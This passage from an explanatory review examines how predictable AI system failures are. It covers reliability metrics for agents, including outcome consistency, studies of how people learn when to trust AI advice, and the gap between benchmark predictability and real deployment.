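Rabanser and colleagues measure this kind of repeatability as part of a set of 12 reliability metrics for AI agents, covering consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with five runs of each task. If p is the agent's success rate on a task, its *outcome consistency* is the average over tasks of

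(2p − 1)² = 1 − 4p(1 − p)

Outcome consistency equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails on each task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time on every task. Because the average of p(1 − p) is also the noise ceiling for the Brier score, a true outcome consistency of 0.6 means that no predictor that runs before the agent does can have an expected Brier score below 0.10. With only five runs per task, an agent with an even chance of success on every task would have an average measured consistency of 0.2 instead of its true value of 0.

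Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks, but not on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. In these tests, the agent rated its own confidence after finishing each task, and a different predictor might rank the models differently. The τ-bench results also come from only 26 tasks, because the other 24 contained errors. Removing them improved the predictability scores.

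A single accuracy figure can hide how a model's failures are distributed. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) uses a stricter score, which counts a prompt as passed only if the model handles all ten slightly different versions of it. On instructions about the number of words to write, GPT-5 fell from 96.0 per cent accuracy to 88.0 per cent on the stricter score, and Qwen3-32B fell from 83.1 to 40.0 per cent. If Qwen's failures had been independent across versions, only about 16 per cent of prompts would have passed. Its failures were therefore concentrated on certain prompts, which gives a predictor a pattern to learn.

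*Beyond accuracy*, a study of language models for automating medical assessment, ran 12 models three times each. Several made no errors when they completed the task but failed entirely on at least one run. Such models may still be usable if the failure is obvious and the user can run them again.

### When people do the predicting

Users often decide for themselves when to trust a system, without a separate predictor. The best-known studies of how well they do this used systems that are now old, but they still test whether people can learn a system's pattern of failures.

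In *Beyond Accuracy* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues had online workers check objects on a simulated assembly line with advice from an AI called Marvin. Workers gained 4 cents for accepting correct advice, lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice, and got nothing for rejecting it, so accepting paid off only if Marvin was at least 80 per cent likely to be right. Marvin failed on objects with certain features, such as small circles, and workers had to discover which features these were. Each condition had 25 workers, and the analysis left out the worst-performing quarter.

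Workers earned more when one rule described the failures than when two did, and less when the objects had more features. When Marvin failed only on objects that fitted the rule, even if not on all of them, the share of workers making the best choice rose towards 100 per cent. When Marvin failed on 85 per cent of objects that fitted the rule and 15 per cent of the others, the share stayed near 50 per cent. Knowing the rule was also worth less in that condition, because accepting advice on the other objects earned an average of 1 cent each, compared with 4 cents when Marvin never failed on them.

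Bansal and colleagues conclude that equally accurate systems can lead to different team performance. Their advice that developers consider giving up a little accuracy for failures that are easier to learn goes further than this result. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) makes a similar suggestion, based partly on a study in which people played a battle game with an AI built to fail in specific situations. Players who understood these situations could switch the AI off, or move their own units to draw enemies away from the places where it would fail.

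People find it harder to learn when a language model will fail because it handles so many kinds of task. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples using questions from 79 tasks. In each example, a person estimated whether a model would answer one question correctly, then revised the estimate after seeing its answer to another. The researchers trained a small language model to predict these revisions and used it to estimate people's beliefs about eight larger models.

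The score measured how well people's beliefs matched the models' results, giving more weight to failures for users who need more confidence before relying on a model. Of the models tested, GPT-4 scored best for users who need 50 per cent confidence, at 0.569, and worst for those who need 99 per cent, at 0.379. Alpaca, a much weaker model, scored 0.466 and 0.392. The reversal is small. At 99 per cent, the score mostly measures how much people doubt a model's wrong answers, largely regardless of how many there are. GPT-4 can therefore come last even if users would accept fewer errors from it in total.

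Vafa and colleagues also give an example that doesn't depend on this score. One model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user might trust the first with arithmetic alone and the second with all three. If the three subjects come up equally often, the first model gets every question the user gives it right and the second gets a third of its questions wrong, even though the second can answer every question that the first can.

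Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, looked for a level of difficulty, as people judge it, below which models could be trusted. They tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on five kinds of task, with 15 ways of wording each prompt. The models failed more often on questions people judged harder, but they also failed on very easy ones, and GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions. In a second experiment, people checked the models' outputs. Both the models and the people checking them made few enough errors to be safe only on easy additions and on a wider range of anagrams. The newest models tested date from 2023, and none used sophisticated reasoning methods, so the results don't show whether current systems still fail on easy questions as often.

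More recently, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether failures on easy tasks put people off. The 577 participants saw an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and make one, three or five errors, on either the easiest or the hardest ones. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. Average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents after one, three and five errors, which would imply success chances of 54, 48 and 42 per cent if participants only wanted to maximise their expected earnings. These implied chances fell much less than the tool's observed accuracy, which was 90, 70 and 50 per cent, though bids also reflected people's confidence in their own prompts.

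Errors on easy diagrams lowered bids by only about 1 cent more than errors on hard ones, a difference that chance could explain. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept unhumanlike failures if the pattern is clear. Their experiment couldn't test this, because both patterns were about equally easy to notice. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) says that little earlier research has compared patterns of AI errors, so there is still little evidence that people benefit from a less accurate but more predictable language model.

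### Systems that look predictable because they fail often

A developer could make a system more predictable by making it worse. Suppose the night-blind car's night failures are random, so the best prediction for every night trip is a 0.6 chance of success. The car's predictor has a Brier score of 0.12, and the car's outcome consistency is 0.52. If the developer changes the car so that it fails on every night trip, both scores become perfect.

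Coverage at fixed risk doesn't improve with this change. At a tolerance of zero, the car can take half of all trips both before and after the change. At a tolerance of 5 per cent, coverage falls from 57 to 53 per cent, because night trips now fail more often.

### From the benchmark to actual use

A system with predictable failures on one benchmark may fail unpredictably elsewhere. Discrimination improved on one of Rabanser and colleagues' benchmarks but not on the other, and PredictaBoard's leading pairs changed on unfamiliar tasks. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns that agent rankings and deployment decisions vary with the sample of tasks, their difficulty, the software that runs the agent and the judge that grades it.

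A buyer can reduce this risk by testing each combination of system, predictor and fallback on their own inputs. One test before deployment isn't enough, because people give a system more of the work they think it does well, which changes the mix of inputs. An update can also make a system that was a good choice a bad one. Bansal and colleagues cite their earlier finding that a more accurate version of an AI can make the team of user and AI perform worse if it introduces errors on inputs where users have learned to trust it.
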